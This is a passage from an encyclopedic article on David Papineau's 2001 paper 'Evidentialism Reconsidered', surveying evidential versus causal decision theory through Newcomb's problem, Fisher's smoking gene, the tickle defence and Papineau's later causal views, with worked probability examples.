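# David Papineau's "Evidentialism Reconsidered" and the defence of evidential decision theory

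## Evidence and causation in rational choice before 2001

"Evidentialism Reconsidered" is a 2001 article in *Noûs* by the British philosopher David Papineau. It is about whether an agent can choose rationally by considering only how probable good outcomes are given each act open to her, or whether she must also consider what each act would cause. Evidentialists hold that these probabilities are enough, and causalists disagree. The formal versions of their views are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). Papineau came to the dispute from the philosophy of causation, where his earlier work included "Probabilities and Causes" (1985), "Can We Reduce Causes to Probabilities?" (1992) and, with Helen Beebee, "Probability as a Guide to Life" (1997).

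The word "evidentialism" also names a separate view in epistemology. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Feldman and Earl Conee hold that a person has justification for a belief exactly when her evidence at the time supports it. The evidentialism in Papineau's title is instead a rule about what to do, and one can accept either view without the other.

### Expected utility

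Both camps tell the agent to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much she values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The probabilities have to depend on the act, as a stock example shows. A student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that she should not study because in both cases she has more fun if she doesn't. She overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns probabilities and utilities to the outcomes. If she studies, she has a 90% chance of passing (utility 1) and a 10% chance of failing (−8), for an expected utility of 0.1. If she does not, she has a 20% chance of passing (5) and an 80% chance of failing (−2), for an expected utility of −0.6, so studying is the better choice.

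This calculation follows the rule that Richard Jeffrey gave in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which is the EDT formula:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)

Here A is an act, and S ranges over mutually exclusive states of the world that together cover every possibility. P(S | A) is the agent's probability for S given that she does A, and u(A & S) is the utility of doing A when S holds.

The formula does not include causation. This does no harm in the student's case, where studying is evidence of passing because it helps the student pass. But one event can be evidence of another without influencing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a coin of unknown bias lands heads, which is evidence that the next toss will also land heads but has no effect on that toss. The dispute arises from cases where the agent's own act is evidence of an outcome it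 does not affect.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known such case, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. The agent knows all this, and also that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

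Given that she one-boxes, the million is there with probability 0.99, so EDT values one-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, the million is there with probability 0.01, so EDT values two-boxing at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, a figure that also appears in *Can you control the past?*. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, and it would do so even with a much less accurate predictor. As Jeffrey observed in *Decision*, one-boxing has the higher value if the million is more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing by more than 0.001, and a predictor who is equally reliable about both acts needs an accuracy just above 50.05% to meet that condition.

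But the money is already in place. If the opaque box holds the million, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing nothing. Taking both boxes is $1,000 better either way, and a friend who had looked inside would always advise it. EDT even recommends paying not to learn what the friend knows. In a variant set as an exercise in the textbook chapter, the predictor will reveal the contents unless the agent pays £100,000. An agent who sees the contents will take both boxes, and a good predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. EDT therefore treats being shown the contents as very bad news, worth a large fee to prevent.

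One-boxers answer that they, unlike two-boxers, leave with a million. Causalists reply that one-boxing is associated with wealth but doesn't cause it, just as people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy but didn't get rich by buying the ticket. They add that the one-boxers who got a million could have had $1,001,000 and took $1,000,000 instead. Neither side has persuaded the other on this point in more than fifty years.

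### The smoking gene

A medical version of the problem did more damage to EDT. In the late 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged researchers to take seriously the hypothesis that smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that a gene disposes people both to smoke and to develop the disease. Fisher was wrong, but his hypothesis is a clear example of a spurious correlation, in which two things are correlated although neither causes the other.

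Jeffrey worked through the case with numbers. Suppose a smoker who believes Fisher thinks there is a 30% chance that she has the bad form of the gene. People with the bad form have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer. For people with the good form, the figures are 50% and 1%. The probability of cancer is then about 9.3% for someone who continues and 2.5% for someone who quits. On the utilities that Jeffrey assigned, quitting has the higher expected utility by 1.8 units, so EDT recommends it, even though on Fisher's hypothesis she would give up a pleasure without protecting herself from cancer. The tobacco companies promoted the genetic story on the assumption that people who believed it would carry on smoking, but an agent who follows the simple EDT formula has the same reason to stop whether smoking causes cancer or only indicates it.

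An evidentialist can stand by one-boxing, since many people share the intuition and the prize for acting on it is large, but very few want to say that the smoker should quit. *Egan and Agents* makes the same comparison, noting that judgement about Nozick's example is uncertain, whereas the medical cases allow a more confident verdict, which philosophers usually count in favour of CDT. Robert Stalnaker had already reached that verdict in a 1972 letter, published as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*. When an act is evidence of a good state but contributes nothing to it, he wrote, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to perform the act. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, accused EDT of commending "an irrational policy of managing the news".

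### Causal decision theory

Lewis's repair uses what he called dependency hypotheses. Each one is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She may not know which is true, but her present act has no influence over which is true. CDT tells her to work out how good each act would be under each hypothesis K, and then to average, giving each hypothesis its unconditional probability:

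U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A & K)

When both are written over the same hypotheses, EDT differs from CDT only in using P(K | A) instead of P(K). Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, located EDT's error in that term. The act is a symptom of K, so P(K | A) differs from P(K), and the EDT agent gives the act credit for a state it only indicates.

In Newcomb's problem, let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, so CDT recommends two-boxing for any value of p. In Jeffrey's smoking example, continuing to smoke is better by 4.2 units for someone with the bad form of the gene and by 4.96 for someone with the good form. Weighting these differences by 0.3 and 0.7 respectively, CDT favours continuing by about 4.7 units.

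In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed a proposal in Stalnaker's letter into a different form of CDT. They replaced the conditional probability P(S | A) with the probability of a counterfactual, "if I were to do A, then S would hold", which *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, by Dorst, writes as A □→ S. Since one-boxing does not affect the contents of the box, the probability that the million would be there if the agent were to one-box is the probability that it is there. The counterfactual version has trouble with chancy acts, because there may be no fact about how a coin would have landed if someone had tossed it. Lewis's version avoids this problem, and the two versions give the same advice wherever their background assumptions hold.

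Stalnaker also saw that an agent may be unsure which kind of correlation she faces. His smoker gives equal probability to the genetic explanation and to the hypothesis that smoking causes cancer. On CDT, she should worry about cancer only to the extent that she believes smoking causes it. EDT does not distinguish between the two hypotheses, since smoking is bad news on either.

### The tickle defence

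Some evidentialists, including Terry Horgan and Paul Horwich, defended one-boxing outright. Eells instead tried to show, in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), that EDT already gives the causalists' answers when used by a reflective agent, without any causal machinery.

The argument relies on screening off. A third factor screens off a correlation between two things if the correlation vanishes once that factor is held fixed. In the smoking case, the gene screens off the correlation between smoking and cancer. Whether they continue smoking or quit, 20% of people with the bad form of the gene get cancer, as do 1% of people with the good form. A smoker who knew her genes would learn nothing more about her health from her choice, so according to EDT she should continue smoking if she enjoys it. She does not know her genes, but Eells thought that she knows something else that screens off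 the correlation just as well.

Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) sets out Eells's "metatickle" defence, which begins from the claim that a common cause must lie behind the correlation between act and state. Eells assumed that such a cause can lead a rational agent to act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best, and that the agent believes this about herself. She can also find out by reflection what her beliefs and desires are. A smoker who notices that she craves cigarettes therefore has evidence, before she decides, that she has the bad gene. Once she has taken the craving into account, her choice gives her no further evidence about the gene, because the gene could influence the choice only through the craving. The probability of cancer is then the same given either act, so EDT recommends smoking. By the same reasoning it recommends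 two-boxing. The name comes from the idea of a "tickle", a felt sign that reveals the common cause, which in Eells's version is the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires.

The first version of the defence also needed the common cause to screen off its effects from each other, a pattern philosophers call a conjunctive fork. Eells and Sober later dropped that requirement in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, but the assumptions about self-knowledge are harder to give up.

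Suppose the gene also affects behaviour by a route that the agent cannot feel, so that of two smokers with identical cravings and opinions, the one with the bad gene is still more likely to smoke. Her choice is then evidence about the gene that introspection did not supply, and EDT again recommends abstaining. Or suppose the gene acts after the decision, by making resolutions fail. An agent who has examined her motives perfectly and sincerely resolved to quit will then still learn something about her genes from whether she does. This fits Jeffrey's own description of the smoker, in which people who have repeatedly "quit" know the cycle of temptation, resolution and betrayal. Huttegger, who is sympathetic to the defence, accepts that EDT and CDT can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her decisions. Lewis and John Pollock objected more generally that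 a theory of rational choice should also advise people who do not know their own minds, and Horwich noted that an agent may know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice.

Brian Skyrms found that EDT can leave even an agent with perfect introspection unable to decide. In his model of deliberation, the agent grows more confident that she will perform whichever act currently looks better, while the correlation between act and state weakens as she nears certainty about what she will do. An undecided agent in Newcomb's problem still sees a strong correlation, so EDT favours one-boxing and she grows more confident that she will take one box. As her confidence rises, the correlation weakens until two-boxing looks better, and her confidence falls again. From many starting points she never reaches a decision, and settles at a point where she is nearly sure that she will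 take one box.

Given these objections, the tickle defence works only for agents of a certain kind and does not show that EDT and CDT must agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau concurs in his 2001 paper. Howard Sobel added that when EDT reaches the right recommendation through the tickle defence, it does so for the wrong reason.

Jeffrey eventually responded differently, arguing in *Decision* that Fisher's smoker has no decision to make, because her genes have already fixed her odds of continuing to smoke and what feels like deliberation is an attempt to discover those odds. On this view, Newcomb problems are not genuine decisions, so they are not counterexamples to EDT. This position is awkward because Jeffrey also thought that a smoker who accepted Fisher's hypothesis would be foolish to quit.

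In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, Horwich (1985) doubted that examples could decide between EDT and CDT. He argued that the two theories give the same advice in normal circumstances, so intuitions about familiar decisions cannot favour one over the other. He instead defended EDT on the general grounds that CDT is more complicated, builds in an arbitrary bias about time, and implies that in some situations every available act is irrational. Gibbard and Harper's story of a man with an appointment with Death illustrates how this last problem could arise. Death predicts the man's movements well, so if the man decides to stay in Damascus, he has reason to think he would be safer in Aleppo, and if he decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think he would be safer in Damascus.

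Horwich's remaining complaint was that CDT separates what an agent ought to do from what she ought to hope for. Under CDT, an agent should take both boxes but should be glad to learn that she is about to take only one. Stalnaker had accepted something close to this in 1972 and saw no problem in it. He wrote that after she takes both boxes, it is rational to bet that the million is missing, and that if she had taken one, it would have been rational to bet that it was there. In his view she has no cause for regret, because a different choice would have changed only the fair odds and not the contents of the box.

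## The argument of "Evidentialism Reconsidered"

Stalnaker's remark about fair odds distinguishes using probability to bet on what a box contains from using it to choose which boxes to take. Papineau and Helen Beebee wrote about betting in 1997, before he turned to the dispute about choice in "Evidentialism Reconsidered" (2001). In the same period he held that causal order consists in patterns of correlation. Someone who accepts both earlier views might expect EDT to follow from them. The account below draws on Papineau's related papers and the Stanford Encyclopedia's brief mention of the 2001 article, not on the article itself, so it leaves open whether he used either view there and what he concluded about EDT.

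Papineau agrees in the article that the tickle defence, one argument for EDT, works only for some agents. This does not settle whether he accepts EDT itself. An evidentialist could accept that limit and defend one-boxing outright, as Horwich did, while a causalist could take it as a reason to give EDT up.

### The probability to act on

An agent can maximise expected utility by her own degrees of belief and still bet badly. In *Probability as a Guide to Life*, Beebee and Papineau (1997) describe Betty, who believes to degree 0.9 that ordinary coins will land heads and so stakes large sums on heads to win small ones. They wanted to know what makes a degree of belief a good one to act on, not what the agent has evidence for. In their sense, it is correct for someone who wants to avoid cancer to give up smoking even if she has never heard that smoking is linked to cancer.

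One candidate for the right degree of belief is the single-case probability, which is the chance of an outcome given all the laws and all the particular facts at the time of the decision. An agent who always acted on it would always choose the act with the highest objective expected utility. Beebee and Papineau nevertheless prefer what they call the relative principle, on which the right degree of belief is the objective probability of the outcome relative to what the agent knows of the situation. Suppose Alma tosses a fair coin, covers it with her hand, and offers the agent a bet that wins £2 if the coin is heads and loses £1 if it is not. The coin has already landed, so the single-case probability of heads is 1 or 0. An agent who hasn't seen it should still act on 0.5, which gives the bet an expected gain of 0.5 × £2 − 0.5 × £1 = 50p.

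The same holds when the outcome is still a matter of chance. In their next example, a radioactive source determines, with equal probability, whether a machine makes device A or device B. The device then prints "heads" or "tails", also by a quantum process. The probability of heads is 0.8 with device A and 0.2 with device B. The agent knows that her device came from the machine but can't tell which type it is. The single-case probability of heads is now either 0.8 or 0.2, but she ought to bet on a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. On Alma's terms the bet is worth £1.40 with device A and −40p with device B, an average of 50p, so she should accept. If she could tell the devices apart, she would refuse the bet on device B and average 70p, so she has a reason to find out which device she has. If she can't find out, she should still accept the bet.

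Relative probabilities are objective because they come from probabilistic laws of the form "the probability of a D being an O is p". One outcome can have several relative probabilities. For example, heads has a probability of 0.5 relative to "a device from this machine" and 0.8 relative to "a device of type A". The agent's knowledge determines which description she should use.

None of this favours EDT or CDT, and Beebee and Papineau expressly set that dispute aside. They chose bets whose outcomes are causally and probabilistically independent of whether the agent accepts, so under both theories she should use the simple probability of heads.

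Suppose we change the example so that the agent already holds a ticket that pays £1 on heads, and she may take or leave a 10p coin on the table. Taking the coin has no effect on the device, but she knows that 80% of people who take it are facing device B and 80% of people who leave it are facing device A. Relative to "a device facing someone who takes the coin", the probability of heads is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Relative to "a device facing someone who leaves it", the probability is 0.68. EDT therefore values taking the coin at 42p and leaving it at 68p, and recommends leaving it. CDT recommends taking it, since she will be 10p better off whichever device is there. Both theories can use objective probabilities relative to what she knows, but the relative principle doesn't determine whether the description should include an act she is still considering.

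Papineau reprinted the 1997 paper as a chapter of *The Roots of Reason* (2003). Arlo Costa, reviewing the book, found that chapter more open to an evidential view of choice than the next one, in which Papineau defends CDT. But the relative principle leaves as much room for CDT as for EDT.

### Causal order from correlations

Papineau's second commitment was a theory of what causation is. The fundamental laws of physics are symmetrical in time, yet causation runs only from cause to effect. In *Metaphysics over Methodology* (2001), Papineau tried to explain this direction by taking probabilistic laws as given and showing how they determine what causes what.

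His model was survey research. Suppose children at private schools get better exam results than other children. The schools may be improving the results, or rich parents may be both paying the fees and raising children who do well anyway. Researchers can check by comparing children whose parents have similar incomes. If the difference between schools disappears within each income group, parental income screens off the correlation, which is therefore spurious.

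The researchers don't have to measure everything that affects exam results. A good night's sleep helps, but if it is unrelated to parental income, it can't make income seem to matter when it doesn't. Only causes of the result that are correlated with the factor under study can do that. Papineau notes that this is also why randomised trials work. When researchers assign a treatment at random, they break its correlation with all the other causes, including those nobody has thought of.

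Screening off doesn't by itself reveal which way causation runs. If C screens off a correlation between A and B, C may be their common cause, but it may also be a step on the way from A to B or from B to A. Papineau therefore adapted a definition from the philosopher Daniel Hausman that relies on independent sources of variation. On this definition, A causes B if and only if:

- A and B are correlated;
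- everything correlated with A is also correlated with B;
- something correlated with B is not correlated with A.

Parental income and exam results illustrate the idea. Sleep is correlated with exam results but not with parental income. If exam results caused parental income, then sleep, which affects the results, would be correlated with income too. So the causation must run from income to results. The definition refers only to correlations, not to causes or to which event came first.

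Cartwright (1979) had already argued that no such reduction would succeed. A cause ought to make its effect more frequent, but background correlations with other causes can hide the increase. In an example Papineau discusses, drinking cola makes people put on weight but also makes them exercise more, and the exercise takes off exactly as much weight as the cola adds, so cola affects weight without being correlated with it. Papineau replied that the two effects would show up as separate correlations at a finer level of detail, among the many small events between the drinking and the weight gain, and that at the lowest level the correlations are the causal order. He admitted that unsympathetic readers would find this speculative. He has since rejected the theory in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (Papineau 2025).

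The cola example is a harder problem for a theory of causation than for a theory of choice. Someone who expects cola to make her exercise more has no weight-related reason to avoid it, and she is right to rely on the lack of correlation between cola and weight gain. Someone who can't exercise because of an injury should look at people who exercise as little as she does, among whom cola drinkers are heavier. In each case the probability of weight gain given what she knows is a good guide. The correlations that threaten EDT are those without a causal influence.

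### From correlations to choice

Ismael and Price, in *Two Bits of Noûs From 1979*, point out that Cartwright's argument parallels the standard objection to EDT. Because some correlations are spurious, Cartwright held that probabilities are not enough for a theory of causal laws, and causalists hold that they are not enough for rational choice. Both objections might be answered in the same way. If Papineau was right in 2001, a spurious correlation differs from a causal one only in what happens to it when other factors are held fixed. An agent who held the right factors fixed would be left with correlations that reflect what her act can achieve. The relative principle already requires her to use probabilities relative to what she knows. So perhaps she can use the probability of a good outcome given her act and everything else she knows, without asking what causes what.

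Suppose a parent is choosing between a private and a state school. At both types of school, 70% of rich children and 30% of poor children get good results, but 80% of private pupils and only 20% of state pupils are rich. Overall, then, 62% of private pupils get good results (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%), against 38% of state pupils. If the parent went by those two figures, she would pay the fees for the sake of the exams. But she knows her own income, and given that income, the probability of good results is the same at either school: 70% if she is rich and 30% if she is poor. Under EDT, she therefore has no reason to pay the fees for the sake of her child's results. This is the correct advice, and she reaches it without using any causal premise.

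Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, works in the opposite direction, explaining causation in terms of choice. The paper argues that causal relations correspond to the evidential relations people use when they decide on one thing in order to achieve another. If the evidence available to a deliberating agent helps to explain what causation is, it matters even more whether that evidence is free of spurious correlations.

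### What the agent does not know

The parent gets good advice because she knows the factor behind the correlation in her own case. But Jeffrey's smoker doesn't know which form of the gene she has, so given everything she knows, her probability of cancer is still about 6.8 percentage points higher if she continues than if she quits.

Papineau's theory of causation doesn't close this gap because, as he stressed in defending it, the metaphysical claim that correlations fix causal order is distinct from the practical problem of discovering that order. Researchers who leave out an important variable may draw the wrong causal conclusions, but this was no objection to his theory, which required only that the complete set of correlations fix the right answer. He contrasted a God's-eye view with the view of limited human researchers, and a smoker who can't observe her genes has the limited view.

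The tickle defence fills the gap with its assumptions about self-knowledge. But *Impartiality and causal decision theory* (1988) describes the defence as allowing that an agent's choices may not perfectly determine what she does, so hidden factors could still act after she has decided. Papineau later argued against EDT with a case of this kind, in which an undetectable chemical makes people smoke whether or not they decide to.

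More knowledge doesn't always help either, because it can create a spurious correlation. In *Metaphysics over Methodology*, Papineau observes that two independent causes become negatively correlated once we know their common effect has occurred. If someone has had a heart attack, learning that she overate makes it less likely that she smoked, because the overeating already accounts for the attack.

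This can mislead an agent who conditions on everything she knows. Suppose that half the population has an anxious temperament, that 10% has a kidney disease unrelated to it, and that people have high blood pressure if and only if they have at least one of the two. Suppose also that 60% of anxious people keep a diary, compared with 20% of everyone else, and that keeping a diary affects neither condition. In the whole population, the risk of kidney disease is 10% with or without a diary. Among people with high blood pressure, it is about 13% for those who keep a diary and 25% for those who don't, because diary keepers are more likely to be anxious, which would explain their blood pressure without kidney disease. If a woman learns that she has high blood pressure and can't tell how anxious she is, EDT gives her a reason to start a diary for the sake of her kidneys, which she didn't have before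 the diagnosis. If she could tell how anxious she was, the correlation would vanish, so here too EDT depends on her self-knowledge.

CDT doesn't need the agent to know which gene or which disease she has, because it averages over the possibilities. Papineau endorsed a rule of this kind in a note to *Metaphysics over Methodology*, published in the same year as the Noûs article. An agent should do C in pursuit of E, he wrote, to the extent that C "non-spuriously increases the probability of E" on average over the situations she might be in. If X ranges over combinations of the other causes of E, leaving out any through which C itself works, this average effect is

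Σ P(X) × [P(E | C & X) − P(E | not-C & X)]

For the smoker, X is the gene. Smoking makes no difference to her risk whichever form of it she has, so the average effect is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0 = 0. EDT yields a difference of 6.8 percentage points only because the weights it gives the two forms depend on whether she smokes.

The formula contains only probabilities, but someone has to decide which factors X should include. The same choice arises in *Egan and Agents*, where Dohrn proposes a repair to EDT. Dohrn tests for a misleading correlation by hypothetically holding fixed some feature that matters to the agent and is correlated with her acts but causally independent of them. The agent doesn't have to know whether she has the feature, but she does have to know that her act doesn't influence it, which is a causal belief.

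Papineau could have answered in 2001 that this causal belief is ultimately a belief about a wider pattern of correlations. But that answer helps causalists at least as much as evidentialists. Jeffrey wanted a decision theory that made no explicit use of causal notions. If causal order consists in correlations, an agent could in principle work out the average effect of each act from probabilities alone, and so follow CDT while respecting Jeffrey's restriction. EDT makes the narrower claim that the right probability to use is that of the outcome given the act. A correlational theory of causation does not support that claim when the agent's knowledge fails to screen off a spurious correlation.

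## Papineau's case for causal decision theory from 2003

An evidentialist can also help the smoker who can't observe her own genes by changing the event she conditions on. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argued that the two camps really differ over whether an agent should use the probability of an outcome given her act, or given an action that brings the act about. Papineau answered this proposal in "Causation as a Guide to Life", the only wholly new chapter of *The Roots of Reason* (2003), where he defends CDT.

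### Acts and interventions

Glymour and Meek worked with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. On Fisher's hypothesis, one arrow runs from the gene to smoking and another from the gene to cancer, so seeing someone smoke is evidence about her genes. Now suppose that experimenters toss a coin to decide who smokes, and everyone complies. The smokers are then no more likely than the non-smokers to have the bad form of the gene. The coin toss is an intervention, which breaks the correlation between smoking and the other causes of cancer and leaves everything else as it was.

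This relies on an axiom called the Causal Markov Condition. Stern explains in *The Chances of Choices* that the axiom implies two things are uncorrelated unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or we have conditioned on something they both cause. Nothing in the graph causes an intervention, so it is uncorrelated with everything it doesn't influence, unless the agent already knows about its effects.

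EDT's formula can give CDT's advice if its probabilities are conditional on interventions. On Jeffrey's figures, the smoker's risk of cancer is 9.3% given that she continues and 2.5% given that she quits. Given an intervention that makes her do either, the risk is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%. In Newcomb's problem, an intervention to take one box does not change the probability of the million, so taking both is worth $1,000 more.

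Glymour and Meek concluded that causalists and evidentialists share a principle of choice but disagree about a matter of fact, which is whether an intervention occurs when someone decides. Causalists think that one does. Glymour and Meek took no stand on which side is right, as Stern (2019) notes in *Decision and Intervention*. An agent will follow CDT's advice if she regards herself as intervening and EDT's if she doesn't. In Papineau's main example, the agent has good reason to think that her act is not an intervention.

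### The addictive chemical

A woman is considering whether to have a cigarette and wants to avoid lung cancer. Whether she smokes depends on whether she consciously decides to (D), and on whether her blood contains an addictive chemical that she has no way of detecting (H). D and H are independent. Arlo Costa quotes Papineau's figures for her chance of smoking:

| | Chemical present (H) | Chemical absent |
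|---|---|---|
| She decides to smoke (D) | 99.9% | 95% |
| She decides not to smoke | 40% | 1% |

The chemical also causes lung cancer, by a separate route, but smoking does not cause it. Among people with the chemical, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often, and the same is true among people without it. The woman knows all this. Papineau thinks that she should smoke if she would enjoy it, and that "there seems no good way for evidentialists to recommend smoking".

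To see what EDT recommends we need some further figures, which are purely illustrative. Suppose that she is 50% likely to decide to smoke, that 20% of people have the chemical, and that the risk of cancer is 80% with the chemical and 10% without it. The probability that she has the chemical, given that she smokes, is then

P(H | smokes) = 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.4) / [0.2 × (0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.4) + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.01)] = 0.1399 / 0.5239 ≈ 0.267

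Her risk of cancer given that she smokes is therefore 0.267 × 0.8 + 0.733 × 0.1 ≈ 0.287. Given that she does not smoke, the probability that she has the chemical is 0.126, and the same calculation gives a cancer risk of 0.188. Under EDT, this difference of almost ten percentage points counts against smoking, although smoking does her no harm.

The correlation remains even if she takes account of what she knows she has decided, as a defender of the tickle defence will want her to. Given that she has decided to smoke, her risk is 0.246 if she smokes and 0.103 if she doesn't. Among people who have decided to smoke, those with the chemical fail to do so once in a thousand times and those without it fifty times in a thousand, so failing to smoke is strong evidence that the chemical is absent. Given that she has decided not to smoke, the figures are 0.736 and 0.192, because ten out of eleven people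 who smoke against their own decision have the chemical. Introspection doesn't help her because the chemical has its effect between the decision and the act.

### Treating the decision as the option

Arlo Costa thought that the evidentialist could handle this example quite easily. The woman should compare deciding to smoke with deciding not to, and leave it to the probabilities whether she then smokes. Since D is independent of H, and smoking has no effect on cancer, her risk is

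P(cancer | D) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

and it is also 0.24 if she decides not to smoke. An evidentialist can therefore recommend deciding to smoke for the pleasure of it. Arlo Costa reached this result by adapting the Manipulation Theorem of Peter Spirtes, Glymour and Richard Scheines, which shows how to calculate the probabilities that would hold after an intervention from a causal graph and the original probabilities. Here the calculation is simple. Nothing in the graph causes D, so conditioning on the decision is the same as intervening on it.

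This is a good reply to the case as Papineau described it. Someone with a 40% chance of smoking against her own decision doesn't fully control whether she smokes, so it is reasonable to treat the decision as her choice. But the reply works only if D and H are independent. Suppose that the chemical also affects decisions, so that 80% of people who have it decide to smoke, compared with 42.5% of people who don't. Half of all people still decide to smoke, but their risk of cancer is now 32.4%, against 15.6% for those who decide not to. Under EDT, a harmless choice again counts as dangerous. To avoid this, the evidentialist has to say either that the woman can feel the desires through which the chemical works, which is the tickle defence again, or that she should treat her decision as an intervention even though she knows that the chemical influenced it.

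Arlo Costa also conceded, crediting the point to Glymour, that the method seems to go wrong if smoking has even a slight effect on cancer. To see how this could matter, suppose we change the original example so that smoking adds five percentage points to the cancer risk of people who have the chemical and nothing to anyone else's. Since 20% of people have the chemical, smoking adds one point on average. But deciding to smoke adds only 0.6 points, because it raises the chance of smoking by only 59.9 points among people with the chemical, many of whom would have smoked anyway. If the woman thinks a cigarette is worth a risk of 0.8 points, she should not smoke if she goes by the one-point figure. If she goes by the 0.6-point figure, she should decide to smoke, because the decision makes her 87 points more likely to get the cigarette, and that is worth a risk of about 0.7 points to her.

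The second calculation measures the effect of deciding, which is arguably what matters to someone who controls only her decision, so it is not obviously a mistake. But it does not measure what smoking would do to her, which was the question in Papineau's example.

Arlo Costa suggested another reading of "intervention", closer to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that answers this question. The woman imagines a policy that either requires or forbids smoking, and deletes the arrows into smoking from her decision and from the chemical. In the modified example, her risk is then 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.25 if she has to smoke and 0.24 if she can't, which is the correct one-point difference. She also doesn't need to use her own probability that she will smoke after deciding not to. Arlo Costa thought this might be the kind of prediction about weakness of will that one makes about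 a third person.

So a version of the intervention method gets these cases right, but only by using causal knowledge. The woman has to know which arrows lead into smoking before she can delete them, and whether any arrow leads from smoking to cancer. The method therefore can't give Jeffrey the theory he wanted, one without causal notions. Arlo Costa thought the chapter's main aim was to reject the intervention method as a way of reducing CDT to conditional probabilities. He thought the method could deal with Papineau's examples, but he agreed that it was still unclear what counts as an intervention in a decision. He also noted that nobody had published a complete theory of how to set up interventions for such problems, except the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn in a 2001 paper.

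The rule Papineau adopted in the book is in effect Lewis's version of CDT. Arlo Costa saw a tension between this rule and the book's last chapter, which argues for conditionalisation, the rule that when someone learns a fact, her new probabilities should equal her earlier probabilities conditional on that fact. He suggested that Papineau might be distinguishing between learning that something is so and supposing it for the sake of a choice. This distinction works well in the chemical case. If the woman finds that she has smoked, and knows nothing about what she had decided, she should raise her estimate of her cancer risk to 28.7%. While she is still choosing whether to smoke, she should use 24% for both options.

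### Whether Papineau changed his mind

The 2003 chapter clearly conflicts with at least one passage in "Evidentialism Reconsidered". Stern quotes Papineau as writing in 2001 that, under evidential theory, agents should do what makes the results they want most probable, and that this "doesn't seem to need any further justification", since everybody wants it to be probable that they will get what they want. Stern takes this to be Papineau's own view. If the rule needed no further justification, the woman in the chemical case would have a reason not to smoke, because she wants to avoid cancer and avoiding it is more probable given that she doesn't smoke. In 2003 Papineau held that this higher probability gives her no reason at all not to smoke.

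The later chapter therefore reverses the earlier statement about the principle, though it is less clear that Papineau reversed his advice about particular cases. In the passage he discusses the appeal of the evidential rule, but not what a smoker with Fisher's gene ought to do. Someone can find the rule self-evident and still recommend smoking, if she thinks that the right probabilities, properly conditioned, always favour it. This was the hope behind both the tickle defence and Glymour and Meek's proposal. It would also explain how Papineau could endorse a non-spurious average effect in *Metaphysics over Methodology* in the same year. On this reading, by 2003 he had given up the idea that the evidential rule could yield the causalist's advice without relying on causal beliefs.

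### Prediction and choice

Papineau returned to the subject in his 2025 *Synthese* article, after giving up the theory that causal order is nothing more than a pattern of correlations. He changed his mind because of cases in which two opposite influences cancel out, as with cola and weight. He concedes that a perfect balance would be a freak occurrence, but he now thinks that its mere possibility refutes the theory.

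In Papineau's new theory, causation depends on laws. One quantity causes another if and only if it comes earlier in an ordered system of deterministic laws. In such a system, each quantity depends on earlier ones and on a "noise term" that covers all the remaining influences, and the noise terms are independent of each other. Blood pressure, for example, might depend on weight, anxiety and noise. One can rewrite the same equations so that weight and anxiety depend on blood pressure, but the new noise terms will be correlated, which shows that the rewritten order is not the causal one. Papineau (2026) develops the theory at length in the book *Causation*.

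This explains why it is useful to know that smoking causes cancer, even for someone who can't tell whether it would cause cancer in her. Let A be smoking and R cancer. Let X be any set of circumstances that would lead to cancer in combination with smoking, and Y any set that would lead to it anyway, such as heavy exposure to asbestos. A smoker gets cancer if X or Y holds, and a non-smoker only if Y does. As long as smoking is independent of these circumstances,

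P(R | A) − P(R | not-A) = P(X or Y) − P(Y) = P(X and not Y)

The right-hand side is the probability that smoking would make the difference between getting cancer and not getting it. For example, if X has a probability of 30% and Y has an independent probability of 20%, the probability of cancer is 44% given smoking and 20% otherwise, so smoking makes the difference in 24% of cases. If the world is not deterministic, the right-hand side measures how much smoking raises the chance of cancer, averaged over the situations the smoker might be in. Papineau concludes that indeterminism makes no practical difference to a rational agent.

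When the act is correlated with another cause of the result, the simple difference is no longer a good measure. Papineau then uses the average effect, which he had already endorsed in 2001 and which compares cases where the other cause is the same. In the original chemical case that cause is the chemical, and the average effect of smoking on cancer is

0.2 × (0.8 − 0.8) + 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.1) = 0

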